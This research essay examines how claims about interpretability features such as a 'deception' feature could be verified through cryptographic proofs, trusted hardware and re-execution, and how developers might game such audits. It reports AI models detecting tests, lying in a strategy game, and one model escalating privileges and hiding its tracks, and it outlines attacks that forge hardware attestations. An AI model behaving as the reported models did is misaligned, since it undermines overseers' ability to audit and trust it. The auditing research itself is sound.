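Figures on tokens and test scores do not show whether a "deception" feature fires on the same prompts in both versions. A feature may respond to a small part of the activation that hardly affects the next token, and conversion could disturb that part without changing the test scores. Conversely, a feature with a high value may keep firing even where the next token changes.

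In the closest measurement, described earlier, Liao and colleagues found that the gap between a reward model's original and proved scores grew with the length of the text. A probe may therefore need a wider margin on a long transcript than on a short prompt. Their result covers a single direction after the last layer, and a dictionary of features from the middle of a network may behave differently.

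A researcher could test that on Qwen2.5, because its weights and Sable's conversion program are both public. The researcher would run the same autoencoder on both versions of the model and, for each feature, count the prompts on which it fires in only one version. The developer of a closed model could run the same test privately and publish the result, but readers would have to trust the developer.

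The comparison has to account for a change of coordinates. Before rounding, Sable's conversion program rotates the activations, which spreads unusually large values over many numbers and reduces the rounding error. The developer has to rotate the feature in the same way. For example, a quarter turn changes (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*), so the activation (4, 1) becomes (−1, 4) and the feature (2, −1) becomes (1, 2). Their dot product is 7 before and after the rotation. If the developer applied the original feature to the rotated activation, the result would be −6, and the feature would appear not to fire.

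### Proving samples of the served computation

In November 2026, Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next, which does not use the integer model. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and proves that random samples of the computation are correct to within rounding error.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights as deployed, their number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens.
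2. The serving software runs as usual while added code records the values that pass between blocks, the small pieces into which the design divides the computation.
3. After the reply is finished, the prover commits to this record, and a hash determines which blocks it must prove.
4. The prover recalculates each chosen block from its recorded inputs and proves that the recorded output is close enough.

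In the earlier rounding example, the exact value of 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008, but the software records 1000 or 1010, depending on the order of the additions. With a tolerance of 8, the check accepts both values but would reject 950. The check on the next block starts from the value the software recorded, so errors from different blocks do not accumulate in the proof. In tests on five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks from matrix products and related steps, and none of 1.96 million rows from other operations.

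The provider proves a statement of this form:

"I hold a record of a computation that follows the committed configuration and produced this reply to this request. Less than a fraction *σ* of the computation is outside the tolerance, and less than a fraction *ρ* of the tokens break the rule for choosing them."

By default, *σ* and *ρ* are both one half. If at least half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times in private would succeed with probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples each from the reading of the prompt, the writing of the reply and the choice of tokens, which makes 315. Lower thresholds need more samples:

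| Threshold | Samples | Proving work compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

At the default threshold of one half, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, which makes every block of the reply bad.

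An interpretability claim needs a much stricter standard, because altering a single layer can change a feature. Suppose a network has 64 layers with two parts each, and the developer alters one of the 128 parts wherever the model reads the prompt. Under Song's rule, the next three parts also count as bad, so about 3 percent of the computation is bad. All 105 samples for the prompt would miss the change about 3.6 percent of the time, so a developer who retried in private would need about 28 attempts on average to succeed. To support a feature claim, the prover would have to check every block that leads from the prompt to the feature.

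Even then, the developer could choose rounding errors that stay within the tolerance but all push the feature's value up. The claim would therefore also need a limit on how much such errors can change the value after 43 layers. Errors are hard to bound tightly across many layers, which is also why guarantees about deep networks are so loose.

Song names two ways a provider could save computation that the design does not reliably detect. In one, the provider ignores earlier tokens that receive very little attention, so the result stays within the rounding tolerance. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 34 to 55 percent of the computation if the proof checked only the outputs of attention. Checking one more value from the attention step lowers the saving to between 19 and 37 percent.

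In the other, the provider replaces the activations of the earlier text with zeros from some layer onward. Song estimates that doing this after layer 6 of 80 would skip 92 percent of the computation for that text, but that only about 4 percent would count as bad. Song considers this an unlikely way to cheat customers, and its effect on the quality of replies is unmeasured. It would be serious in an audit, because a feature computed from those activations in a later layer would have only zeros as input.

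Overhead and the remaining gaps also keep FlashProve-Next from production use. Its fullest test was the 450-second proof mentioned earlier, for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That test needed only 153 samples because an outside source supplied the random seed and the target guarantee was weaker, a one-in-a-million chance of error. The commitment needs a separate one-time proof, which took about an hour on a consumer chip and a minute to check. The commitment also takes 64 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

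Song's tests on larger models were more limited. A proof for a 30-billion-parameter model that was serving requests took 1.49 seconds, but it left the sampled weights public. The Lean work covers 696 definitions and theorems with no unfinished steps, but the argument that the newest and fastest version of the prover hides the weights is still incomplete.

### Linking the audited model to live replies

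Outside evaluators currently have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves. A published commitment could provide the link if audit proofs and proofs of live replies both refer to it:

1. The developer publishes the commitment *C* to the finished model where everyone can see that it is the same for all customers.
2. It proves the claims in its system card about the weights behind *C*.
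3. It answers customers in the ordinary way and keeps what it needs to prove the replies later.
4. After the replies have gone out, customers or a regulator pick some at random, and the developer proves that they came from the weights behind *C*.

If the developer secretly uses another model for 1 percent of requests, there is only about a 5 percent chance that a random sample of 300 replies will include none from that model. The developer must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, as with the challenges that South and colleagues propose. According to Razzaq, Anthropic lists a similar use for FlashProve, in which regulators enforce a rule that companies may serve only approved models.

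With the current FlashProve, the fourth step works only if the company serves the integer model. By default, the proof checks the model's most likely next token. If customers get a floating-point model that disagrees with the integer one at 6.8 to 9.4 percent of positions, even an honest company would fail roughly one check in 11 to 15. Readers could allow for that failure rate, but a substitute that behaves much like the audited model might then go unnoticed. Most services also choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice.

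Another option is to commit to the weights exactly as deployed and prove once that the integer weights follow from them by a published conversion rule. The developer could then use the integer weights to prove claims about features and the deployed weights to prove live replies. Song's one-time proof contains a similar step, which connects the deployed numbers to the integers used in the checks, but nobody appears to have combined the two kinds of proof. The conversion proof would establish only where the integer weights came from, so the developer would still have to measure whether the features behave the same way under both sets of weights.

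As with those challenges, a valid proof does not show that the committed model wrote the reply. But the customer loses nothing if the committed model would have chosen the same tokens. Hardware attestation is the tool for establishing what a particular machine ran.

### Updates, system prompts and filters

A commitment fixes one set of weights, so after any update, however small, the developer has to make a new commitment and repeat all the earlier proofs. This takes little compute for a claim about 1,000 short prompts, by the estimates above. Repeating the proof of a claim that took months of research may take a lot of work, because a feature found in one version may have moved or disappeared in the next.

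With the commitments, readers could at least tell when a finding is about a different version of the model. Anthropic's findings about grader awareness, for example, come from versions that differ from the final models. If Anthropic had proved those findings in zero knowledge, the commitment in the proofs would not have matched the one on the deployed model's replies.

A system prompt changes the activations without changing the weights. It contains instructions that the provider puts before the customer's request, often without showing them. Activations at later tokens depend on everything before them, so a feature that fires on 900 prompts by themselves may fire on more or fewer when the system prompt comes first. The developer can account for this by committing to the system prompt and including it in every run it proves. In FlashProve-Next, the system prompt has its own part of the commitment,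 so changing it doesn't require a new commitment to the weights, though the audit claims would still need new proofs.

Many products also contain other models. A classifier may block a request before it reaches the main model, and a second model may summarize the main model's reasoning for the customer. FlashProve-Next covers neither, though Song notes that a provider could give each its own commitment. FlashProve-Next also does not establish that results from web searches and other tools are true.

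A proof about a model's weights can leave out the safeguards around it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights but not their safeguards, so a plain commitment to the weights could be the same for both, and a proof about a feature would apply equally to the two products. To prove which safeguards a customer's request went through, Anthropic would also have to commit to the classifiers and to the rule that decides what happens when one of them is triggered. For the apps that pass some requests from Claude Fable 5 to a Claude Opus model, the statement being proved would need to include commitments to both models and to the routing rule.

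## Who chooses the data, the dictionary and the claim

Suppose the proof software has no bugs and the developer serves exactly the model it committed to. It proves that a "deception" feature fires on 900 of 1,000 deceptive prompts and on 50 of 1,000 honest ones. One could argue that there is nothing left for an auditor to do. The argument needs five premises:

1. The claim is a computation.
2. The proof shows that the developer carried out this computation with the committed weights.
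3. The prompts are representative of the text the model will meet in use.
4. The developer did not pick the claim from many others that it tried.
5. The feature measures what its label says, here deception.

Cryptography can secure the first two, but the others depend on choices about data, claims and labels. A proof is still valid when those choices are bad.

### Representative prompts

A model can score high on the audit data and very low on other data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99 percent on the audit data and less than 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution. In fairness audits, their models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and about as unequally as possible on other data. Most of these tests used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are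 preliminary.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly exposed. In three of the six, the developer supplies the data the proof depends on. The other three are exposed if the audit uses a public dataset, a use their papers mention. The cryptography is not broken, but soundness covers only the dataset named in the statement, and readers want to know about data outside it. An additional proof that the developer trained the model correctly doesn't extend the guarantee to that data.

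The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor chooses the data, as in Liang and colleagues' protocol. Luck and colleagues call their version commit-sample-prove. It also requires the auditor to draw new examples at random, independently of the model and its training data. The developer then proves how the committed model performs on them.

Such a sample works like an opinion poll. The result is probably close to the true rate, and the auditor can calculate how close. Suppose the auditor wants a feature to fire on at least 90 percent of deceptive prompts and allows a margin *δ* of 2 percentage points. The developer passes if the feature fires on at least 88 percent of the *n* sampled prompts. A feature with a true rate of 90 percent or more could fail by bad luck, and one with a true rate below 86 percent could pass by good luck. Luck and colleagues' formula for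 error rates, which applies equally to firing rates, limits the probability of either mistake to

2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 prompts and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2*e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. With 1,000 prompts and the same margin, it gives 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing. A margin of 1 point needs 40,000 prompts for the same certainty as the first case. The larger samples are practical because 10,000 prompts take only about 26 H100-hours to prove.

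Finding new prompts for every audit may be harder than paying for the proofs, because a developer that has seen the prompts can tune its next model to them. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data regularly, hiding the data with multi-party computation, or auditing continuously on users' requests. A public source of randomness could select prompts from a large existing collection, but the developer might have tuned the model to the whole collection. Someone outside the developer's control therefore has to write or gather new prompts, though they do not need to see the weights.

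The guarantee covers only the population the auditor samples from, and nobody can randomly sample the deceptions a model will attempt next year. Test conditions can also differ from use in important ways. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which a car's software behaved differently during a test. Language models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In its April card, Anthropic reports signs of this in 7.6 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in automated audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. The rate was about 0.3 percent in about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use, although Anthropic warns that false signs might be more common in real, higher-stakes situations. When the company suppressed the corresponding directions in an earlier version, some kinds of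 misaligned behavior became modestly more frequent. New audit scenarios would not remove this difference between audits and ordinary use.

### One claim picked from many

Suppose a false claim has a 5 percent chance of passing because the sample happens to favor it. If a developer tests 20 independent false claims, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The developer can then publish a valid proof of one that passed and never mention the other 19. Stronger cryptography would not prevent this, because the 5 percent chance comes from random variation in the sample.

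*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. It compares many directions in the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the correlations are significant at the 5 percent level. In a dictionary of a million features, about 50,000 would pass such a test by chance.

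Readers can correct for this if they know how many claims the developer tested. With 20 claims, they can require each to pass a test that a false claim passes only 0.25 percent of the time, which brings the chance of any false pass back to about 5 percent. The developer would have to make the number of attempts public:

1. In a public log, it registers the commitments to the model and the dictionary, together with a numbered list of statements and their thresholds.
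2. An outside source then supplies the prompts.
3. The developer publishes a result for every statement on the list, and readers treat a missing proof as a failure.

Each part of the registration removes one way for the developer to adjust the claim. Otherwise, the developer could train another dictionary to see if its "deception" feature does better, lower the threshold until the count reached 900, or narrow "fires on deceptive prompts" to "fires on deceptive prompts about money". The prompts also have to come from a source the developer doesn't control. If a hash of the registration selected them, the developer could privately try different registrations until a false claim passed, as a prover can with Fiat–Shamir challenges.

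Experiments before registration do little harm to the registered claim. The developer may test thousands of features on its own prompts and register the best one, but a feature that did well only by luck will probably fail on new prompts.

Registration cannot reveal results that the developer chose not to register. Suppose a developer has two dictionaries, and the "deception" feature fires on 3 percent of customer replies in one and on 0.1 percent in the other. The developer can register the second result and leave out the first, and the proved number will still be true. Different measures of one concept can also disagree, as the two tests for staged scenarios in the Sonnet 5 card did, and a proof of either result would be valid without the other. A developer could also register claims under several names. Since a commitment hides its content, nobody could tell that 20 seemingly unrelated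 entries were attempts at the same claim.

### Whether the label fits

The proof shows that the feature fires on 900 prompts that somebody labeled deceptive. These prompts may have other things in common, such as words like "secretly", and the feature may respond to those.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for another label, "reasoning". They selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, as researchers often do to find such features. They then took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that activated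 the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

A possible explanation from Ma and colleagues is that an autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features, so it tends to keep a simple cue that always accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and lose the more varied pattern of the reasoning itself. A developer could honestly prove that its "reasoning" feature fires on 95 percent of reasoning texts even if the feature only detects "wait".

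The evidence on deception is mixed. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a game in which each secretly led one faction and could win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In a Llama model, turning deception features up or down did not stop the lies. The samples were small, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

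*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few features that are almost always on under truthful instructions and off under deceptive ones, or the reverse. But because the instructions differ, the features may be responding to the order to deceive. A model that lies without being told to would have no such order in its prompt.

Changing a feature and observing the effect, as in an ablation, does not settle its meaning either. In one transcript from Anthropic's April card, the model searches for credentials. Pushing its activations away from a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made the search less frequent because the model did not consider searching. Pushing them moderately toward the feature had the same effect, but because the model refused the task more often. A developer who proved only one of these results would mislead people about what the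 feature does.

Controls can rule out some bad labels, and the developer can prove the results of these controls in the same way as the original claim. For example, an auditor could write honest prompts that contain the same suspicious words as the deceptive ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with randomized versions of the model. One such comparison, which needs little extra computation, replaces the feature with 20 random directions drawn from a public source after the commitment. If the feature is no better than a random direction, the chance that it separates the prompts better than all 20 is at most 1 in 21.

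### Whose dictionary

A developer that trains its dictionary twice, changing only the random starting values, may not find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features. Only 30 percent of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other, compared with 42 percent for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

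Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues got a better result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. Their definition of a match is looser, and dictionary size probably matters too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8 percent for dictionaries of 512 features to 54.5 percent for dictionaries of 32,768.

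Most features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features, which rarely reappeared, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable features respond to word fragments or punctuation. But together they cover roughly the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each run divides the region differently.

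A two-dimensional example shows how the choice of dictionary could change a claim. One dictionary has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The activation (4, 1) has the values 4 and 1 in the first dictionary and 3.2 and 2.6 in the second. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but with a threshold of 3.5, a feature fires only in the first.

It would therefore be useful to know that a feature appears in several dictionaries. The developer could easily prove that features in ten committed dictionaries point in nearly the same direction. But it could have copied the feature into all ten by hand, so it would also have to prove how it trained them. A typical autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) was trained on 500 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, proving the activations for that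 many tokens would take about 1,260 H100-hours and cost about $3,200. The developer would also have to prove the roughly 120,000 updates to the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that the usual scores are poor evidence of a dictionary's quality. They trained autoencoders in which some parts were kept at or near their random starting values. These scored almost as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated measure of interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. A proof that a dictionary has a low reconstruction error and few active features therefore does not establish that its features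 are the ones the model uses.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested image models and found that comparing features with concepts people had marked in the images clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while one common score hardly distinguished them. If the annotations are public, a developer could prove its score on such a comparison.

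### Claims of absence

Developers also draw conclusions from inactive features. In another episode from the April card, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". A developer could prove that none of 500 listed features exceeded its threshold at those tokens. Concluding that the model did not intend to see the answer also assumes that at least one of the 500 would have been active if the model had intended to.

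A badly chosen dictionary can make such a claim trivially true. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme example of a dictionary with offsets so large that the same harmless features are active whatever the model does. A "deception" feature with an offset of −1,000 would never fire. A claim that a feature is absent should therefore come with a proof that it fires on known examples.

The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so each dictionary lacked some that a researcher would have recognized. Training more dictionaries helps mainly with features that appear in many training runs. If a feature appears in half of runs, ten dictionaries would all miss it only about once in 1,000 times. If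 it appears in 1 percent of runs, they would all miss it about 90 percent of the time.

Rare behavior is a particular problem because a dictionary may lack the features for it. When some of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were active far more often than others, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent ones. A feature for hiding evidence is probably rarely active in ordinary text, so it could easily be missing from the dictionary. A developer can prove that a stated dictionary contains no feature that meets a stated test on stated prompts, but this does not prove that the model has no such feature, just as a failed search for a backdoor does not show that there is none.

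### Exploration, and a proof with every answer

Some findings begin before there is any statement to prove. In an episode from the April card, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this was to keep later file comparisons clean. Features related to strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup. A proof could now confirm those activations, but someone first had to notice that the cleanup was suspicious.

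In Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework for audits with zero-knowledge proofs, people write down in advance the audit's purpose, the item to be examined and the proof method. The proofs cover "well-defined computational statements", and auditors then judge whether the system complies with the law. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework, because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses.

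AI agents could make part of the exploration provable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the root cause more often when they had a tool that translates activations into text. If the agent is a fixed program, *F* could include the whole investigation. The proof would then have to cover every token the agent and its tools produced, which would take far more computation than proving a claim about one feature. The developer could also train its model to mislead a published agent, so someone else would have to choose the agent after the commitment.

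A simpler proposal is for a human auditor to choose each prompt and measurement, and for the developer to return the result with a proof. The auditor can pick new prompts after the commitment, test a label with counterexamples and follow up on surprising results. At FlashProve's pace of about a minute per prompt, 1,000 prompts run one after another would take about 16 hours.

Two of the schemes in Luck and colleagues' survey already work in a similar way on small models. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about the decision in their case, but guarantees nothing before the model is in use. OATH checks fairness on the requests customers send. It assumes that the developer, the customers and the auditor do not collude, since a developer working with customers could fill the sample with easy cases.

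Questions with proofs have other limits:

- **Permitted measurements.** The developer has to restrict the questions, because enough exact answers would disclose its activations. The auditor therefore cannot collect the data needed to train a dictionary of its own.
- **Secrecy.** The developer sees every question, so it learns what the auditor suspects and can prepare its next model.
- **Browsing.** With access to the weights, an auditor could look through all the features active in a transcript and come across one that nobody had thought of. An auditor who receives only answers has to suspect something first.
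- **Selection by the auditor.** An auditor who asks 20 questions and publishes one answer creates the same problem as a developer who does so. Publishing every question with its proof would prevent this, and a second auditor could continue from there without needing access to the weights.

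## Trusted hardware, re-execution and spot checks

Trusted hardware would let an auditor's program look through all the features active in a transcript without revealing the weights to the auditor. Re-execution and spot checks take less computation than a proof. All three methods require trust that a zero-knowledge proof does not.

### An audit inside protected memory

Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, which the machine's operator cannot read, and signs a record of what it ran. The signed record is called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that works as follows:

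1. The processor loads a public program into protected memory and records its hash.
2. The program creates a fresh encryption key. The processor signs this key and the program's hash with a secret key held in the chip.
3. The developer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with that of the published program. If both are right, it encrypts the weights so that only the program can read them. The auditor does the same with the audit code and test data.
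4. The program decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the audit code on the weights. The code outputs a single result.
5. The processor signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, code and data to the result. The program publishes the statement in a public log.

The model can later answer customers on the same kind of machine. The program checks that the hash of the weights matches that of the audited model, and the processor signs each reply together with the audit result. This shows that the audited model produced the reply, which a valid proof does not show.

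Schnabl and colleagues tested only benchmarks of a model's output, but audit code could also read activations. It could list every feature that exceeds its threshold in a transcript, rerun the model with each one removed, or train the auditor's own dictionary. The model can run in its usual floating-point arithmetic. The developer does not see the audit code, so it does not learn what the auditor suspects. But this hidden code might copy weights into its output, so the output has to be short.

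The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's trusted hardware, which had no GPU. It scored 51.4 percent on MMLU and processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 58.9 percent and 202 tokens per second for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with protection, $2.61 on a similar processor without it, and $0.12 on the GPU. Protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by about another 22, making the total about 48 times the GPU cost.

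At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, checking the earlier claim about one feature on 1,000 prompts would cost about $59, nine times the estimate for a FlashProve proof of a much larger model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about 5. They noted in 2025 that a protected model still had to fit on a single GPU.

The prototype needed a 4-bit model, so its results also describe a converted version of the original. The design partly addresses this by having the program do the conversion itself and the processor sign the hashes of both versions. As with an integer model, someone would still have to test whether the conversion preserves the features.

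### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a report about a program that never ran, and a reader cannot tell that report from a real one. Researchers published several attacks in 2026 on the main server systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia's protected GPUs depend on these systems because the GPUs work only alongside a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

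- **Stolen keys.** With less than $1,000 of equipment, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection at all.
- **A false identity.** De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a $159 device that an intruder can install in minutes. On TDX, it lets a program with a backdoor pass attestation as the trusted program.
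- **No physical access.** XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that uses only software. Whoever controls the host machine can read and change protected memory, or forge valid reports.
- **Leaking data.** *SKYFALL* describes how software on the host can recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines, which could include a model's weights.

A client can also verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports this problem in a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented it. The audit design above should avoid the problem because the developer encrypts the weights with a key that is part of the attestation.

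According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope because they expect the data center's operator to keep intruders out. Intel has also indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

In an audit, the machine's operator may be the party under suspicion. If the developer hosts the machine, it has physical access and a motive to forge a good result. If an auditor or cloud company hosts it, the developer can no longer tamper with the machine directly, but the host might steal the weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from machines in verified locations, which requires someone to vouch for the location, or only from listed processors known to be physically secure.

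Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools. Of 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI models, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But that readiness assumes that the deployer cooperates, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break every system a reader relies on. But each added system increases the developer's risk, because breaking any one of them is enough to leak the weights.

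### Repeating the run

Re-execution needs no special hardware. Someone who holds the weights runs the model again on the same text and compares the results. This is simple if the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, because any difference between the two runs' activations then reveals an error.

Ordinary serving software does not give exact agreement between runs, because of floating-point rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always chose its most likely next token. Software that fixes the order of operations can remove most of this variation, but only when both runs use the same model, program and type of chip. Otherwise the checker has to allow a tolerance.

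Storing all the activations for later comparison would take too much space, so researchers compress them into fingerprints. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values from the last layer for every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. Decoding the positions requires one more 2-byte number, so the fingerprint takes 258 bytes instead of 262 kilobytes. The checker reruns the model and tests whether the largest values are close enough to the recorded ones.

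In Ong and colleagues' tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as some reductions in the precision of the weights. Their own fingerprint multiplies the activation by a few random directions. For example, the activation (4, 1, 7) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 3.2. If rounding changes the activation to (4.01, 1, 6.98) in the second run, the result is 3.206, which is close enough to match. If a cheaper model produces (3.5, 0.9, 7.2), the result is 2.82, which is clearly different. With fingerprints from just two tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original.

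A feature's value before ReLU is an activation multiplied by a direction, plus an offset, so a checker could compare it in the same way. The tolerance matters here too, because two honest runs could count 900 and 897 prompts above the threshold. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, switching to different serving software changed the results about as much as storing part of the computation at lower precision, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

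In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues warn that a fingerprint, like a valid proof, does not show that the model wrote the text. This limitation does not affect claims about how a model's activations respond to a fixed transcript, because those claims do not depend on who wrote the transcript.

Rerunning a model to check a reply takes less time than generating the reply did, because a model reads text 3 to 10 times faster than it writes it. The main obstacle for outsiders is that the checker needs the weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate server that reruns the replies of a company's model to catch an intruder who hides stolen weights in them. They estimate that with the server, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Such a server protects the company, but outsiders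 would still have to trust whoever runs it.

Two weight holders who disagree can settle the matter without repeating the whole computation in front of a judge. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts a known method for this. Suppose two auditors get different results from a 64-layer model. They compare hashes of the activations after layer 32. If the hashes match, the error is in a later layer. Otherwise, it is in layer 32 or earlier. Six such comparisons identify the layer, and further ones narrow the dispute to a single operation that the judge can check. The method works if at least one auditor is honest, but it needs reproducible arithmetic because any rounding difference would change the hashes.

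### Opening one random path

Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol, published in March 2026, needs no second weight holder. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each run, the two sides then do the following:

1. The developer commits to all the activations and sends the output.
2. The verifier sends a random number. It selects one of the model's output values, then one of the activations that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
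3. For each value on this path, the developer reveals all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recalculates each value. For example, the activations 4 and 1 with the weights 2 and −1 must give 7.

For Llama-2-7B, the developer took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and the verifier took 12.4 milliseconds to check. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The data for one path is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the zkLLM proof. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap in proving time, taking roughly a fortieth of zkLLM's time per token on a newer chip, but the gap is still large.

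The speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The protocol is meant to catch a developer who runs a noticeably different model and commits to the activations from that run, but the evidence that it does so is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5 percent on average. The base model's activations did not fit the chat model's weights on any path they tested. They also tried to forge activations that would fit, and none of about 3.5 million path tests came close to passing.

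These results do not cover a developer who changes a single activation and computes everything after it correctly. A random path passes through that activation with a probability of at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of activations in the widest layer. With 4,096 activations, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 percent chance of finding the change. But each path reveals all the weights that feed into one activation in each layer, so the developer would by then have disclosed about 95 percent of the weights in the layer containing the change. More generally, the chance of finding one altered activation is no higher than the expected share of its layer's weights revealed. A false feature claim may need only a small alteration, so this protocol is poorly suited to checking such claims.

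Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the opened values with a zero-knowledge proof that covers only the sampled path, which would let the developer open many paths without revealing the weights. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole run, but they have not built it. FlashProve-Next likewise proves random samples of a computation.

Another kind of spot check hides test tokens inside the customer's request. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the customer encrypt the prompt in a form the provider can still compute on. The customer adds three test tokens, whose correct outputs are already known, at random positions. The provider cannot tell which tokens are tests, so if it substituted a cheaper model, it would get them wrong. One version of the method was about 15 times faster than the fastest zero-knowledge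 proof they compared it with on Llama-2-7B. But they assume the weights are public, and a trusted party has to prepare the correct outputs.

### The methods compared

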